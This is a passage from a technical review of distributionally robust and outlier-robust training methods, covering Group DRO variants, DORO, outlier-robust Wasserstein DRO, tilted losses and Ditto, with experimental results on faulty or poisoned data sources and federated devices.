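| Ordinary Group DRO | 24.3 | 22.7 | 48.7 | 31.9 |
| D³-MOPD | 24.8 | 22.6 | 48.8 | 32.1 |
| RDS-MOPD | 26.4 | 23.4 | 48.9 | 32.9 |
| Without the noise remedy | 25.5 | 22.7 | 48.7 | 32.3 |
| Without the spike remedy | 25.7 | 23.4 | 48.7 | 32.6 |
| Without the worst-case step | 26.0 | 23.3 | 49.4 | 32.9 |

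Despite its three instabilities, ordinary Group DRO did better than fixed proportions in every domain. D³-MOPD, which favours the domains that are improving fastest and has no worst-case objective, did slightly better than Group DRO. Removing the worst-case step from RDS-MOPD made results slightly worse in mathematics and code and better in instruction following, but left the overall average unchanged. RDS-MOPD's improvement over D³-MOPD therefore seems to come mainly from handling noise and spikes.

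The paper also includes a test with a faulty source, which is rare in this literature. From step 30, Chen and colleagues added random noise to the code teacher's scores, which raised its measured loss about 2.5-fold. D³-MOPD reduced code's share of the prompts to 0.179, while RDS-MOPD kept it at 0.325, almost the same as without the fault. The student's loss fell further with RDS-MOPD in both mathematics and code. The test did not include ordinary Group DRO, and it lasted only 60 steps, with three updates of the shares.

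Because the noise averaged zero and changed at every call, much of it would cancel out over many prompts. Code was still worth practising. A teacher that made the same mistake every time would be a harder case. If the mistake began partway through training, the teacher's loss would rise above its earlier best, and the worst-case step could double its share before rescaling. If the mistake was there from the start, the student would learn it as readily as correct answers, and the loss would look normal.

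### Groups of annotators

Developers also train language models on human preferences, with annotators choosing the better of two answers. Two methods from 2024 apply worst-group training to these preferences. In MaxMin-RLHF, Chakraborty and colleagues group annotators with similar preferences, fit a reward model to each group, and train the language model to raise the lowest expected reward among the groups. Ramesh and colleagues' group robust preference optimisation uses no reward models and gives more weight to groups with a high preference loss, much as Group DRO does.

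The main experiments in both papers use groups whose preferences really differ, so they don't test how the methods perform with unreliable annotators. The coin-flip example suggests that the second method could perform badly. If one group always chooses answer A and another clicks at random, minimising the higher of their losses leads the model to choose A with probability 1/2, whereas minimising regret would lead it to choose A with probability 4/5.

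If the second group instead always chose answer B because its buttons were swapped, both objectives would leave the model with no preference. The result would be the same if the group actually preferred B.

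## DORO: discarding the highest-loss examples before optimising the worst case

Group DRO and DoReMi require a record of which source each example came from. Without one, developers often apply DRO to single examples and hope that the worst-served group accounts for most of the high losses. This is partly justified for CVaR, the average loss over the worst α share of examples. CVaR is at least as high as the average loss of any group that makes up a share α or more of the data, so lowering it lowers an upper bound on each such group's loss. But the highest-loss examples also include mislabelled and corrupted ones. *DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) studied how much harm these do and proposed discarding the highest losses before looking for the worst case.

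### Removing outliers from COMPAS

The first experiment trained a small neural network on 5,049 people from COMPAS, a data set for predicting whether someone will commit another crime within two years. It compared three training objectives: average loss, CVaR and chi-squared DRO, which lets an adversary reweight the examples up to a limit on the chi-squared divergence. It measured average accuracy and the lowest accuracy among four overlapping groups (white, other races, male and female).

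Both DRO methods did worse on both measures than training on the average loss, and their accuracy jumped up and down during training. Their losses fell steadily throughout, so the optimisation was working and the problem was the objective.

Zhai and colleagues then trained a model on the average loss, removed the 200 examples with the highest losses, and repeated this with the rest. Five rounds removed 1,000 examples, a fifth of the data. On the remaining 4,049, both DRO methods became stable and accurate. When the researchers flipped 20% of the remaining labels at random, DRO got worse again, while training on the average loss got only slightly worse.

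The flipped labels are the stronger evidence because they are known to be wrong, whereas the 1,000 people may mostly have had correct records. Reoffending is hard to predict, and all the models were right only about 69% of the time. If a model confidently predicts that someone will not reoffend and they do, the loss is high even though the data are correct. So the first part of the experiment shows that DRO performs worse when there are examples the model cannot fit, whether the cause is a fault or a high noise floor. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure may miss some outliers and remove some sound examples.

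### How the method works

DORO assumes Huber's contamination model, in which an unknown share of the training data is bad. The user chooses ε, the share of examples to discard, and α, the share to treat as the worst case. Each training step discards the ε share with the highest losses, then optimises the model on the worst α share of the remaining examples.

1. Draw a batch of examples, compute their losses and sort them.
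2. Leave out the ε share with the highest losses.
3. Compute CVaR or the chi-squared DRO risk on the rest.
4. Change the model slightly in the direction that lowers this risk.

DORO leaves examples out of the current batch only, and they can return in a later one. In its theoretical form, it removes the share ε of the data whose removal most reduces the worst-case loss, then reweights the rest to make the loss as high as possible.

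Suppose that ten examples have losses of 9, 3, 2 and seven 1s. With α = 0.2, CVaR averages the two highest, which gives 6, and the example with a loss of 9 gets half the weight. With ε = 0.1, DORO first drops that example. A fifth of the remaining nine is 1.8 examples, so the worst share consists of the 3 and eight tenths of a 2:

(3 + 0.8 × 2) / 1.8 ≈ 2.56.

The chi-squared version is more sensitive to a single example. At the same α, its limit is loose enough for one example out of ten to take all the weight, so the risk equals the highest loss in the batch. Trimming lowers the risk from 9 to 3.

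If the loss of 9 came from a wrong label, dropping the example is clearly right. If it was the only example from an honest but unusual source, that source has no weight in this step, whereas plain averaging would have given it a tenth of the weight.

*Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination* (2026) combines trimming and reweighting in the same way for models of the time until an event, such as a patient's death. The loss in the standard Cox model is not a sum of separate losses for each person, so sorting no longer gives the right weights, and the method uses gradients to set them instead.

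### Results on photographs and comments

The two larger tests involved recognising blond hair in 162,770 photographs from CelebA and toxic text in 269,038 online comments from CivilComments. Each data set had 16 overlapping groups. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Method | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group | Comments, average | Comments, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 95.0 | 53.9 | 92.0 | 64.6 |
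| CVaR | 82.8 | 66.4 | 89.1 | 63.9 |
| CVaR with DORO | 92.9 | 72.2 | 90.5 | 68.0 |
| Chi-squared | 83.9 | 67.8 | 90.1 | 65.6 |
| Chi-squared with DORO | 82.2 | 68.3 | 90.1 | 67.2 |

DORO's clearest gain was with CVaR on CelebA, where dropping only two examples from each batch of 400 raised worst-group accuracy by almost six points and recovered most of the average accuracy that CVaR had lost. The chi-squared version gained half a point for the worst group, well within the margin of error, and lost almost two points of average accuracy. On the comments, the worst group gained about four points with CVaR, but the margins of error overlap. DORO also had an advantage in tuning, because ordinary DRO is DORO with ε fixed at 0, while the researchers searched for DORO's best ε as well as its best α.

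On COMPAS, DORO improved the worst group's accuracy by 0.9 points for CVaR and 1.9 for chi-squared, which put both slightly ahead of training on the average loss. The best setting for this dataset discarded a fifth of every batch.

DORO also made training steadier, but accuracy still varied considerably between epochs (passes through the data). On CelebA, the standard deviation of average accuracy across epochs fell from 11.5 points to 4.0 for CVaR and from 8.9 to 1.6 for chi-squared. For worst-group accuracy, it fell from 21.5 to 16.8 for CVaR and from 19.1 to 13.0 for chi-squared. Training on the average loss gave standard deviations of 0.7 points for average accuracy and 8.6 for worst-group accuracy. With swings this large, a model's accuracy depends heavily on which epoch's version the developer keeps.

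### What the theorems guarantee

Suppose that the root-mean-square loss on clean data is at most σ for every model. Zhai and colleagues prove that the model with the lowest CVaR-DORO risk has a CVaR on clean data within

(2σ/α) √(ε/(1 − ε))

of the best achievable, provided that ε is at least the true share of contamination. The error therefore shrinks roughly as √ε. If the losses have fewer extreme values, so that their 2k-th moment is bounded, the rate improves to ε^(1 − 1/2k). For chi-squared DRO it is only ε^(1/2 − 1/2k), and k must exceed 1. With k = 2, cutting contamination from 1% to 0.01% reduces the CVaR bound about 32-fold, but the chi-squared bound only about threefold.

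No method can improve on these rates, and the proof has the same form as the choice between a boiler room and a broken sensor. Take α = 0.1, ε = 0.01 and σ = 1, and suppose there are only two models. Model A has a loss of 10 on 1% of the training examples and 0 on the rest. Model B has a loss of 0.5 on every example. If the 1% are genuine, A's average loss on its worst tenth of examples is 1, which is 0.5 higher than B's. If they are contamination, A's loss on clean data is 0, which is 0.5 lower than B's. The training data are identical in both cases, so any fixed rule for choosing between the models will, in one of them, pick the model whose loss is 0.5 higher. The upper bound with these numbers is 2.0.

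A further theorem concerns the worst group directly. If every group makes up at least a share α of the clean data, the highest group loss is at most the larger of two quantities, three times the CVaR-DORO risk and

(3σ/α) √(ε/(1 − ε)).

With α = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the second quantity is 3.02σ, which is a very weak guarantee. Under any model, a group with a tenth of the data can't have an average loss above σ/√0.1, or 3.16σ, because its examples alone would then push the overall root-mean-square loss above σ. The theorem can improve on this limit by less than 5%. In general, it gives a tighter bound than σ/√α only when ε is below about a ninth of α. The smallest group in CelebA has 0.85% of the examples, so ε would have to be below 0.1%, but the experiments used 0.5% and 1%.

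The experiments also used values of α between 0.1 and 0.25 on CelebA, far above the smallest group's share of the data. CVaR at such an α is not an upper bound on that group's loss, even with clean data, so the theorems don't explain the good results for the worst group.

### Discarding an honest group

The smallest group in CelebA is blond men, with 1,387 photographs. A batch of 400 contains three to four of them on average, and the chi-squared version of DORO dropped the four highest losses from each batch. If blond men had the highest losses, the method could have excluded nearly all of them from training. In the comments dataset, ε = 0.01 amounts to about 2,690 examples, and three of the 16 groups are smaller than that: toxic comments that mention LGBTQ people, those that mention Christians, and those that mention one of the less common religions.

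Worst-group accuracy rose in these tests, so the discarded examples can't have consisted mainly of the groups that needed help. But when the researchers varied ε on CelebA with α fixed at 0.2, worst-group accuracy peaked at ε = 0.005 and then declined. Zhai and colleagues conjecture that about 0.5% of the data are outliers. The peak could equally mark the point where losing good examples starts to do more harm than removing bad ones does good. Nobody checked whether the discarded photographs were outliers.

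Setting ε too low can remove the protection altogether. Suppose that 90 of 100 sensors read 0 and ten read 10, and that the server uses CVaR with α = 0.1. Discarding the ten highest losses gives w = 0. Discarding nine gives w = 1.1, because the one remaining sensor that reads 10 makes up about a ninth of the worst tenth. Discarding five gives w = 5, the same as with no trimming, so an operator who expects only half the actual number of faults gains nothing. If the ten sensors are in fact working correctly in boiler rooms, discarding all ten does harm, because the prediction for each of them is then ten degrees too low.

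### Choosing a model without group labels

DORO doesn't use group labels during training, but the results in the table depend on them. After every epoch, the researchers measured each group's accuracy on a separate validation set, and they kept the model with the highest worst-group accuracy. They also tried three selection rules that don't need group labels. The table shows worst-group accuracy on CelebA, in per cent.

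| Selection rule | Average loss | CVaR | CVaR with DORO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best worst-group accuracy | 53.9 | 49.9 | 72.2 |
| Best average accuracy | 45.8 | 39.3 | 45.4 |
| Lowest CVaR | 44.8 | 38.7 | 39.8 |
| Lowest CVaR-DORO risk | 44.5 | 38.8 | 41.3 |

(CVaR used α = 0.2 here, to match DORO, instead of its own best setting of 0.1.)

Without group labels, DORO loses its advantage over average training. Even when models are selected by DORO's own risk, DORO reaches 41.3%, compared with 44.5% for average training under the same rule. Zhai and colleagues treat this as an open problem and note that, without some assumption about the groups, no selection rule can be proved better than choosing the model with the highest average accuracy.

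A developer with labels for the validation set can use the method as tested, but those labels must be trustworthy. If a validation group came from a faulty source, the rule would favour whichever model had best learned that source's errors.

### Outliers with ordinary losses

Trimming by loss also fails when the bad examples don't have the highest losses. Li and colleagues show this in their work on DRO with contaminated data, using the simple task of estimating a mean with squared error. They set α = 1, which reduces DORO to trimming.

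The clean data follow a standard normal distribution in d dimensions. When d is large, nearly every clean point lies about √d from the true mean. The adversary puts all the outliers at a single point, also at distance √d. With d = 10,000 and 10% outliers, the ordinary mean of the data is 10 units from the true mean, towards the outliers. The squared distance from this shifted mean is about 10,100 for a typical clean point and 8,100 for each outlier.

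DORO therefore discards clean points and keeps every outlier. The next estimate is more than 11 units from the truth, further than the mean it started with. This wrong estimate also has a lower DORO risk than the true mean, so a better algorithm would not help here. Li and colleagues nevertheless present the result as a failure of the algorithm, which has no proof of convergence. The example does not contradict Zhai and colleagues' theorem. The losses are about 10,000, so σ is at least that large and the theorem allows an excess loss in the thousands, while the actual excess is a little over 120.

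Among real sources, the nearest equivalent is a device with consistent errors that the model has begun to learn. Its losses fall as the model fits those errors, and a device that works correctly may then have the highest losses.

### Outlier-robust Wasserstein DRO

Another line of work uses where the data points lie instead of how large their losses are. In *Outlier-Robust Wasserstein DRO*, Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee (2023) consider data in which all the points may first move slightly, and an adversary then replaces a share ε of them with arbitrary points.

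The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that data must move to turn one into the other. Ordinary Wasserstein DRO trains the model to minimise its highest expected loss over all distributions within some distance ρ of the training data. Outliers distort this distance, since moving 1% of the data by 1,000 units adds 10. Nietert and colleagues use a version that ignores the ε share of the data that adds most to the distance. They also require the worst-case distribution to have a limited spread around a robust estimate of the centre.

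If the clean data vary by at most one unit in every direction, the resulting model's loss on clean data exceeds the best possible by at most a constant times

L(ρ + √(dε)),

where d is the number of dimensions and L is how fast the best model's loss can change as a data point moves. They prove that no method can improve on this in general. With ε = 0.01 and 100 dimensions, the second term is 1. If the best model's loss depends on the data only through k weighted sums, k replaces d, so a single sum reduces the term to 0.1. To match the guarantee, the operator must know ρ and either ε or the spread of the clean data, at least roughly. Upper limits on these quantities are enough for a weaker guarantee.

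Li and colleagues object that the objective can favour outliers. With ρ = 0 and no limit on spread, it becomes the average of the highest 1 − ε share of losses. In the batch of ten above, it would drop one of the 1s and keep the 9. However, Nietert and colleagues include the limit on spread in their definition and describe it as necessary. The limit stops the adversary from using a distant outlier without moving it, so this protection depends on knowing in advance how widely clean data vary. An honest source far outside that range would also lose its influence.

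### Cleaning the gradients

Li and colleagues treat contamination and the later shift separately. For losses with a limited slope, such as absolute error or logistic loss, the worst-case loss when inputs shift by an average distance of up to ρ is the average loss plus a penalty of ρ times the steepest slope times the size of the model's parameters. The contaminated data then affect training only through averages, which robust statistics can estimate.

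At each step, the method needs a weighted average of the examples' inputs. It finds the direction in which the weighted inputs vary most, reduces the influence of the points furthest out in that direction, and repeats. This would expose the cluster of outliers in the previous example, because they raise the variance along one direction from 1 to about 900, even though their distances from the centre look normal. The limited slope of the loss also limits the damage a wrong label can do.

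The method's √ε error bound, unlike Nietert and colleagues' general bound, doesn't grow with the number of dimensions, d. It requires the clean inputs to have bounded variance and the sample size to be roughly proportional to d/ε.

This method's penalty depends on the model's parameters, not on which groups have high losses. It therefore prepares the model for small future changes in the inputs but gives no extra weight to a minority that average training serves badly. If that minority is smaller than ε and has unusual inputs, the cleaning step can also suppress it.

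### Bad examples on otherwise honest devices

*Distributionally Robust Federated Learning with Outlier Resilience* (Wang, Yi and colleagues, 2025) adds outlier protection to the minimax objective over devices. In its method, DOR-FL, the adversary chooses mixture weights, as in agnostic federated learning, and also chooses a distribution near the resulting mixture. The adversary may reweight the data as well as move them. Removing 10% of the data counts as the same small change however far away those points lie, so a modest limit on the adversary is enough to include the clean distribution.

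But the contaminated distributions are still in the set. To make the adversary less likely to choose them, the server supplies an outlier score before training starts, and each device subtracts an example's score from that example's loss. Apart from that score, the method strongly favours high losses, because it weights examples by an exponential of their adjusted loss and the server increases the weight of devices where this exponential is large. For convex problems with bounded losses, Wang and colleagues prove convergence at a rate of 1/√T over T steps, plus an error from solving each device's inner problem approximately. The rate is the same whatever the score, so the theorem does not show that the method removes outliers.

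The tests used synthetic data and census records. In the synthetic test, 5% to 10% of each device's examples were multiplied by a factor of 7 to 9. The comparison methods were agnostic federated learning, a Wasserstein method with fixed device weights, and a combination of the two.

| Method | Synthetic, overall (%) | Synthetic, worst device (%) | Income, overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | – | – | 83.1 |
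| Agnostic | 61.5 | 60.4 | 81.7 |
| Wasserstein, fixed weights | 77.1 | 69.2 | 76.7 |
| Both combined | 74.5 | 67.0 | 79.5 |
| DOR-FL | 95.4 | 84.6 | 84.6 |

The synthetic result is rare direct evidence of how badly agnostic federated learning can perform when some examples are corrupted. But the test did not include average training, so it can't separate the harm done by the minimax objective from the harm that outliers do to any method. DOR-FL was also the only method with an outlier score, so without a test of average training with the same score, it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the new objective.

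In the synthetic test, the score was an example's squared distance from an estimate of the clean mean, and accuracy stayed high even when that estimate was off by five standard deviations. For the census data, the researchers gave high scores to people with capital gains above $20,000 but an income of $50,000 or less. Such records are unusual, but nothing shows that they are wrong, since someone with a low salary might have sold a house. Wang and colleagues warn that examples that are outliers on one device may be valuable rare cases on another, and they leave the design of a suitable score for each task to whoever runs the server.

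DOR-FL addresses bad examples within each device's data, and the paper states explicitly that the method doesn't address devices that are corrupt as a whole. If the score misses a miscalibrated sensor's readings, maximising over the mixture weights still shifts weight towards that sensor. A score based on distance from the usual temperature would flag those readings, but it would also flag accurate readings from the boiler room.

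The other three methods can in principle handle a wholly faulty source, because they allow the contaminated share ε to fall anywhere in the data, even entirely on one device. But they need all the examples in one place. Suppose ten devices hold 100 examples each, one device is entirely faulty, and ε = 0.1. If a server could rank all 1,000 losses and the faulty ones were the highest, DORO would discard exactly those 100 examples. In a federated network, where each device can rank only its own losses, every device would discard ten examples. The faulty device would keep 90 bad examples, and the other nine would lose 90 good ones in total.

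## Tilted losses and Ditto: fairness objectives tested with poisoned devices

DORO needs all the examples in one place to find a device whose examples are all faulty. In federated learning, researchers have more often softened the worst-case objective with rules that lie between the average and the maximum. *Ditto* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2021) measures how one of these rules performs when a fifth, half or four fifths of the devices are faulty. It also proposes giving each device its own model, so that damage to the shared model matters less.

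### Between the average and the maximum

Li and colleagues adapted the power rule, which they call q-fair federated learning, from α-fairness, a formula for sharing a wireless network among its users. α-fairness maximises Σ p_i u_i^(1−α)/(1−α), where u_i is the benefit to user i. Replacing benefits with losses, and α with −q, gives the power rule's objective, which the server minimises. *Proportional Fairness in Federated Learning* (2022) points out that this substitution leaves out an important case, α = 1, where the network operator maximises the sum of the logarithms of the benefits. The corresponding objective would be Σ p_i log f_i, which may not be convex even if every f_i is. It would also weight each source by p_i/f_i, favouring sources the model already serves well.

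Under the power rule, a source with ten times another's loss counts 10^q times as much. A practical difficulty is that the right step size also changes with q. In Li and colleagues' algorithm, each device sends two things, its weighted gradient f_i^q g_i and the number

h_i = q f_i^(q−1) ‖g_i‖² + L f_i^q,

which limits how fast that weighted gradient can change. The server divides the sum of the weighted gradients by the sum of the h_i to get its next step. The constant L needs tuning only once, at q = 0. In the more practical version, q-FedAvg, the change in the model after several local steps takes the place of the gradient.

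A crashed device can greatly slow this algorithm. Suppose the tenth sensor has crashed, as in the earlier example, and always returns a loss of 100. At q = 1, with L = 2, the crashed device adds 200 to the divisor and nothing to the sum of gradients. Getting from w = 1 to w = 0.1 then takes about 560 steps, compared with six without the device. The server may run out of rounds before it reaches w = 0.

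Pillutla and colleagues' superquantile rule, or CVaR, instead caps each source's weight at 1/(αn). Its objective is the lowest value, over all thresholds η, of

η + (1/αn) Σ max(f_i(w) − η, 0).

Only sources with losses above the threshold affect the gradient. If a share ε of the sources is faulty and has the highest losses, together they get a share ε/α of the weight, or all of it if ε is at least α. For example, if ε = 0.2, they get 40% of the weight when α = 0.5 and all of it when α = 0.2.

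This cap matters most when a device reports a false loss. Suppose nine of ten devices have a loss of 2 and the tenth reports 30. The tenth device's weight is 0.2 under CVaR over the worst half, 0.63 under the power rule with q = 1, and 0.65 under exponential tilt with t = 0.1. If it reports 300 instead, its weight stays at 0.2 under CVaR but rises to 0.94 under the power rule and to almost exactly 1 under the tilt.

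The relative weight of two sources depends on the ratio of their losses under the power rule, and on the difference under tilting. Adding the same noise floor to every source's loss therefore makes the power rule's weights more equal but doesn't change the tilted weights. Measuring the loss in different units changes the tilted weights but not the power rule's.

### How the tilted loss works

Li, Beirami and colleagues (2023), in *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning*, give the fullest account of exponential tilt, which they call tilted empirical risk minimisation (TERM). The tilted loss is R(t; w) = (1/t) log S, where S is the average of exp(t f_i(w)) over the n sources. The gradient of log S is the gradient of S divided by S, and the gradient of S is (1/n) Σ t exp(t f_i) ∇f_i. The factors of t and n cancel, leaving

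∇R = Σ λ_i ∇f_i, with λ_i = exp(t f_i) / Σ_j exp(t f_j).

As t approaches 0, log S also approaches 0, so by L'Hôpital's rule (log S)/t has the same limit as the ratio of the derivatives of log S and t. The derivative of log S with respect to t is Σ f_i exp(t f_i) / Σ exp(t f_i), which at t = 0 is the ordinary average of the f_i.

For large positive t, the highest loss dominates. The average S is at most exp(t f_max), and at least a 1/n share of it, because the highest loss alone contributes that much. Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

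f_max − (log n)/t ≤ R(t; w) ≤ f_max.

The tilted loss R approaches the largest loss as t grows. With 500 sources and t = 1, R is only guaranteed to be within 6.2 of the largest loss, so training with t = 1 can still be far from worst-case training. By the same argument, R lies between f_min and f_min + (log n)/|t| for negative t, so it tends to the smallest loss as t goes to minus infinity.

For positive t, the tilted loss also equals

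max over λ of [Σ λ_i f_i − (1/t) Σ λ_i log(nλ_i)].

The tilted loss is equivalent to agnostic federated learning with the Kullback–Leibler penalty that Deng and colleagues suggested, so a large enough false loss still dominates it. When t is small, the tilted loss is roughly the average loss plus t/2 times the variance of the losses, so minimizing it makes performance more even.

Li and colleagues tested this on a network of 23 sensors that classify vehicles. Federated averaging reached an average accuracy of 85.3%, but only 42.1% on the worst tenth of the devices. Setting t = 0.1 raised accuracy on the worst tenth to 70.7% and left the average at 85.3%. The power rule did about as well on the worst tenth, at 70.4%. These results show how much a fairness objective can help when all the sensors are honest, as they were here.

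"Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization" also tested negative tilt on unreliable sources. It simulated 100 annotators labelling a set of small photographs, with 20 annotators always right and 80 labelling at random. Tilting the annotators' losses with t = −2 gave an accuracy of 82.5%, as good as removing the 80 bad annotators by hand. This can work even though the bad annotators are in the majority, because random labels don't agree with one another. As the model learns from the 20 good annotators, their losses fall, which raises their weights.

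However, the good annotators in this test were all alike. If one had correctly labelled an unusual kind of photograph, their loss would also have been high, and negative tilt would have given them less weight.

Negative tilt also makes the objective non-convex, so Li and colleagues start at t = 0 and lower t gradually. They warn that negative tilt can fail when the outliers are structured. In a synthetic regression, it fitted the clean points even when scattered outliers made up 80% of the data, but it fitted the outliers when they made up 40% and followed a consistent pattern. Li and colleagues also warn that a badly chosen t can magnify the effect of corrupted data if the developer doesn't understand the data set well.

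### One tilt for examples and another for devices

In 2020 Li and colleagues had already proposed using both signs at once. The inner loss of source i, with m_i examples and example losses ℓ, is

R_i(τ) = (1/τ) log[(1/m_i) Σ exp(τ ℓ)],

and the outer objective combines these:

J(t, τ) = (1/t) log[Σ (m_i/m) exp(t R_i(τ))].

A negative τ reduces the weight of the highest-loss examples within each source, and a positive t gives more weight to sources whose remaining loss is high. This should help an honest source on which the model performs badly, without letting a few corrupted records increase its weight.

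The main tests used classes, not devices, as the groups. On a data set about HIV-1, Li and colleagues made one class twenty times as rare as the other and shuffled 30% of the labels. Accuracy on the rare class was 24.0% with training on the average loss and 77.8% with the two tilts, and overall accuracy rose from 83.1% to 90.0%. The gain was smaller when the errors followed a pattern. In another test, they swapped 40% of the labels between similar classes of photographs, such as cats and dogs, and made those classes rare. Accuracy on those classes was 52.9% with training on the average loss and 58.5% with the two tilts. HAR, a more complicated method, reached 63.5%.

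The inner tilt can discount a device's faulty examples only if its other examples have lower losses. Suppose a tenth of a device's examples have a loss of 100 and the rest have a loss of 0. The average is 10, but with τ = −2 the inner loss is only 0.05, so the device appears well served. If every example has a loss of 100, as on a miscalibrated sensor, the inner loss is 100 whatever τ is. With t = 0.1, the outer tilt then gives this device about 22,000 times the weight of one with a loss of 0.

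When a device labels at random among ten classes, about a tenth of its labels are right by chance. If the model's loss is near 0 on those examples and 5 on the others, the device's average loss is 4.5, but its inner loss with τ = −2 is about 1.15. The method therefore gives some protection against a device that labels at random, but none against one that makes the same mistake every time. It also gives an accurate sensor in a boiler room the same extra weight as a miscalibrated one.

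Zhang, Mares De La Cruz and Wang (2025), in *FedTilt*, extend the idea to three tilts. Two apply within each client, one over the examples in a class and one over the classes, so that a model doesn't neglect any class of a client's data. The third is on the server, which minimises

(1/q) log[(1/n) Σ exp(q · dist(w_i, w))],

where w_i is the model from client i and q is here the tilt. With squared distance and q = 0, the answer is the plain average of the models.

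A positive q moves the shared model toward the most distant client, which Zhang and colleagues count as fairness between clients. In the limit of large q, a single faulty client has as much influence as under the minimax objective, but here it doesn't have to report a loss. A negative q gives less weight to distant clients, whether they are faulty or only unusual. Zhang and colleagues present this as an unavoidable trade-off between fairness and robustness, and tune the tilts for each data set.

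### Poisoning whole devices

The *Ditto* experiments apply the faults to whole devices. Li and colleagues picked devices at random, made them faulty, and measured accuracy only on the honest ones, so a method could not gain by learning the errors. They used three kinds of fault:

- **Mislabelling:** the device trains as instructed, but on labels flipped between two classes or, if there are more classes, chosen at random.
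- **Random updates:** the device sends random numbers.
- **Model replacement:** the device multiplies a harmful update so that it dominates the average.

The table gives accuracy, in per cent, when some devices mislabel their data. The Fashion MNIST pictures are spread over 500 devices, each with five of the ten classes. FEMNIST contains handwritten digits and letters in 62 classes from 205 writers, with one writer per device. The tilted loss is applied across devices with t = 1.

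| Data | Training | No faults | 20% mislabelled | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion MNIST | Average loss | 91.1 | 89.7 | 85.5 | 75.3 |
| | Tilted loss | 90.9 | 75.1 | 63.7 | 54.7 |
| | Each device alone | 87.6 | 87.4 | 87.6 | 87.9 |
| FEMNIST | Average loss | 80.4 | 77.3 | 72.7 | 57.4 |
| | Tilted loss | 80.9 | 63.6 | 56.2 | 47.8 |
| | Each device alone | 62.8 | 62.0 | 62.7 | 60.7 |

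Without faults, the shared models trained with the average loss and the tilted loss are almost equally accurate. When a fifth of the devices have mislabelled data, accuracy on Fashion MNIST falls by 1.4 points with averaging and by 15.8 with tilting. Honest devices would then do better to train alone than to join a federation that uses the tilted loss. The tilted loss is meant to make accuracy more even across devices, but with the mislabelled data it becomes less even. On Fashion MNIST, the standard deviation of accuracy across honest devices rises from 7 to 12 points with tilting and stays at 8 with averaging.

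The weights explain much of this. If labels are uniformly random over ten classes, no model can have an average loss below log 10, or 2.3. If the honest devices' loss has fallen to 0.3, each mislabelled device gets at least 7.4 times the weight of an honest one at t = 1. If a fifth of the devices are mislabelled, together they get at least 65% of the total weight.

Random labels alone shouldn't change which label the model gives the highest probability. This holds in an idealised model that gives one probability to the correct label and splits the rest equally among the other nine. With 20% of devices mislabelled, it gives the correct label a probability of 0.82 under the average loss and about 0.45 under the tilted loss. With 50% mislabelled, the probabilities are 0.55 and 0.30. The correct label remains far more likely than any other in all these cases, so accuracy would not fall with unlimited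 data. The drop in the experiments must therefore come from training on limited data, where most of the tilted gradient is noise. Li and colleagues describe the tilted model as overfitting to the corrupted devices. They also tried t = 2 and t = 5, and accuracy under mislabelling fell further as t rose.

Random updates did even more damage to the tilted loss on FEMNIST. With 20% of devices faulty, its accuracy was 44.0%, compared with 77.4% under averaging. Model replacement hurt both methods badly. On Fashion MNIST, the tilted loss did worse than averaging when 10% of devices took part in the attack (65.3% against 75.3%) but better when 20% did (60.1% against 55.1%).

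Tilting also reduced accuracy more on some data sets than on others. Li and colleagues included the vehicle sensors on which a tilted loss had greatly helped the worst devices. With 20% of these sensors mislabelled, accuracy was 84.7% under averaging and 72.1% under tilting with t = 1. On a version of FEMNIST where each of 100 devices had only five classes, accuracy with 20% of devices mislabelled was 65.7% under averaging and 64.4% under tilting. On posts from Stack Overflow, mislabelling hardly changed either method's accuracy, which was only about 15% to begin with.

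With 80% of devices mislabelled, the vehicle result reversed, with 26.0% accuracy for averaging and 40.4% for tilting. The task has two classes, so mislabelling swaps them, and a model that learns from the majority is wrong most of the time. The honest devices then have the high losses, so giving high losses more weight helps them. The reversal didn't occur in the other two-class test, on CelebA, where tilting remained slightly worse than averaging.

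### Filtering rules under the same attacks

Li and colleagues also tried several rules that remove or limit suspicious updates. The median takes the middle value of each parameter. Clipping shortens any update longer than the median length. Krum keeps only the update closest to its neighbours, and multi-Krum averages several such updates. Two other rules use k, the expected number of faulty devices in each round. One drops the k longest updates, and the other uses only the update from the device with the (k + 1)th highest loss. For these two rules and both versions of Krum, Li and colleagues gave the server k, which a real server would not have.

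The paper concludes that each rule was either more robust than averaging but less fair, or not robust at all. The clearest support comes from the version of FEMNIST with five classes per device. With no faulty devices, averaging reached 72.0%, Krum 45.7% and the median 7.9%. Each character appears on few devices, so the updates that help the model recognize it are probably in the minority for most parameters, and the median discards them even though the devices that sent them are not faulty.

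Aggregation rules that rely on agreement between devices also fail when most devices are faulty. When 80% of FEMNIST devices had mislabelled data, accuracy was 11.5% for multi-Krum and 6.0% for the median, compared with 57.4% for plain averaging.

The verdict is too harsh on some of the milder tests. On Fashion MNIST with half the devices mislabelled, multi-Krum reached 88.9% and averaging 85.5%, with the same standard deviation of 10 points across devices. Dropping the longest updates did equally well. (The theory of such rules, discussed below, concerns what this protection costs when the server expects more faults than there are.)

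### A personal model for each device

All the objectives so far produce one model, so an honest unusual device and a faulty one compete for influence over it. Ditto lets each device k keep a personal model v as well. The device chooses the v that minimises

F_k(v) + (λ/2) ‖v − w*‖²,

where F_k is the device's local loss and w* is the shared model. Here λ, without a subscript, is the strength of the tie to the shared model and has nothing to do with the mixture weights λ_i. At λ = 0 the device trains alone, and as λ grows its model approaches the shared one.

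Training alternates between the two models. In each round, a chosen device receives the shared model w, trains it on its own data and returns the change as usual. It then takes some steps on its personal model,

v ← v − η [∇F_k(v) + λ(v − w)],

where η is the step size. The personal model never leaves the device, so the method sends nothing extra. The server can combine the shared updates by any rule it likes. Li and colleagues used averaging in most of their experiments.

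In the network of ten sensors, averaging gives a shared model of w = 1. With λ = 1, each of the nine ordinary sensors gets a personal model of 0.33, and the tenth gets 7.

If the tenth room is a boiler room, its prediction is now three degrees too low instead of nine. If its sensor is broken, its prediction is seven degrees too high, but the predictions for the other nine rooms are off by only a third of a degree. The server still can't tell the two cases apart, but most of the resulting error now falls on the tenth room. The error in the other rooms still has no fixed limit, however, because their personal models move to M/30 if the broken sensor reads M.

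### How strong the tie should be

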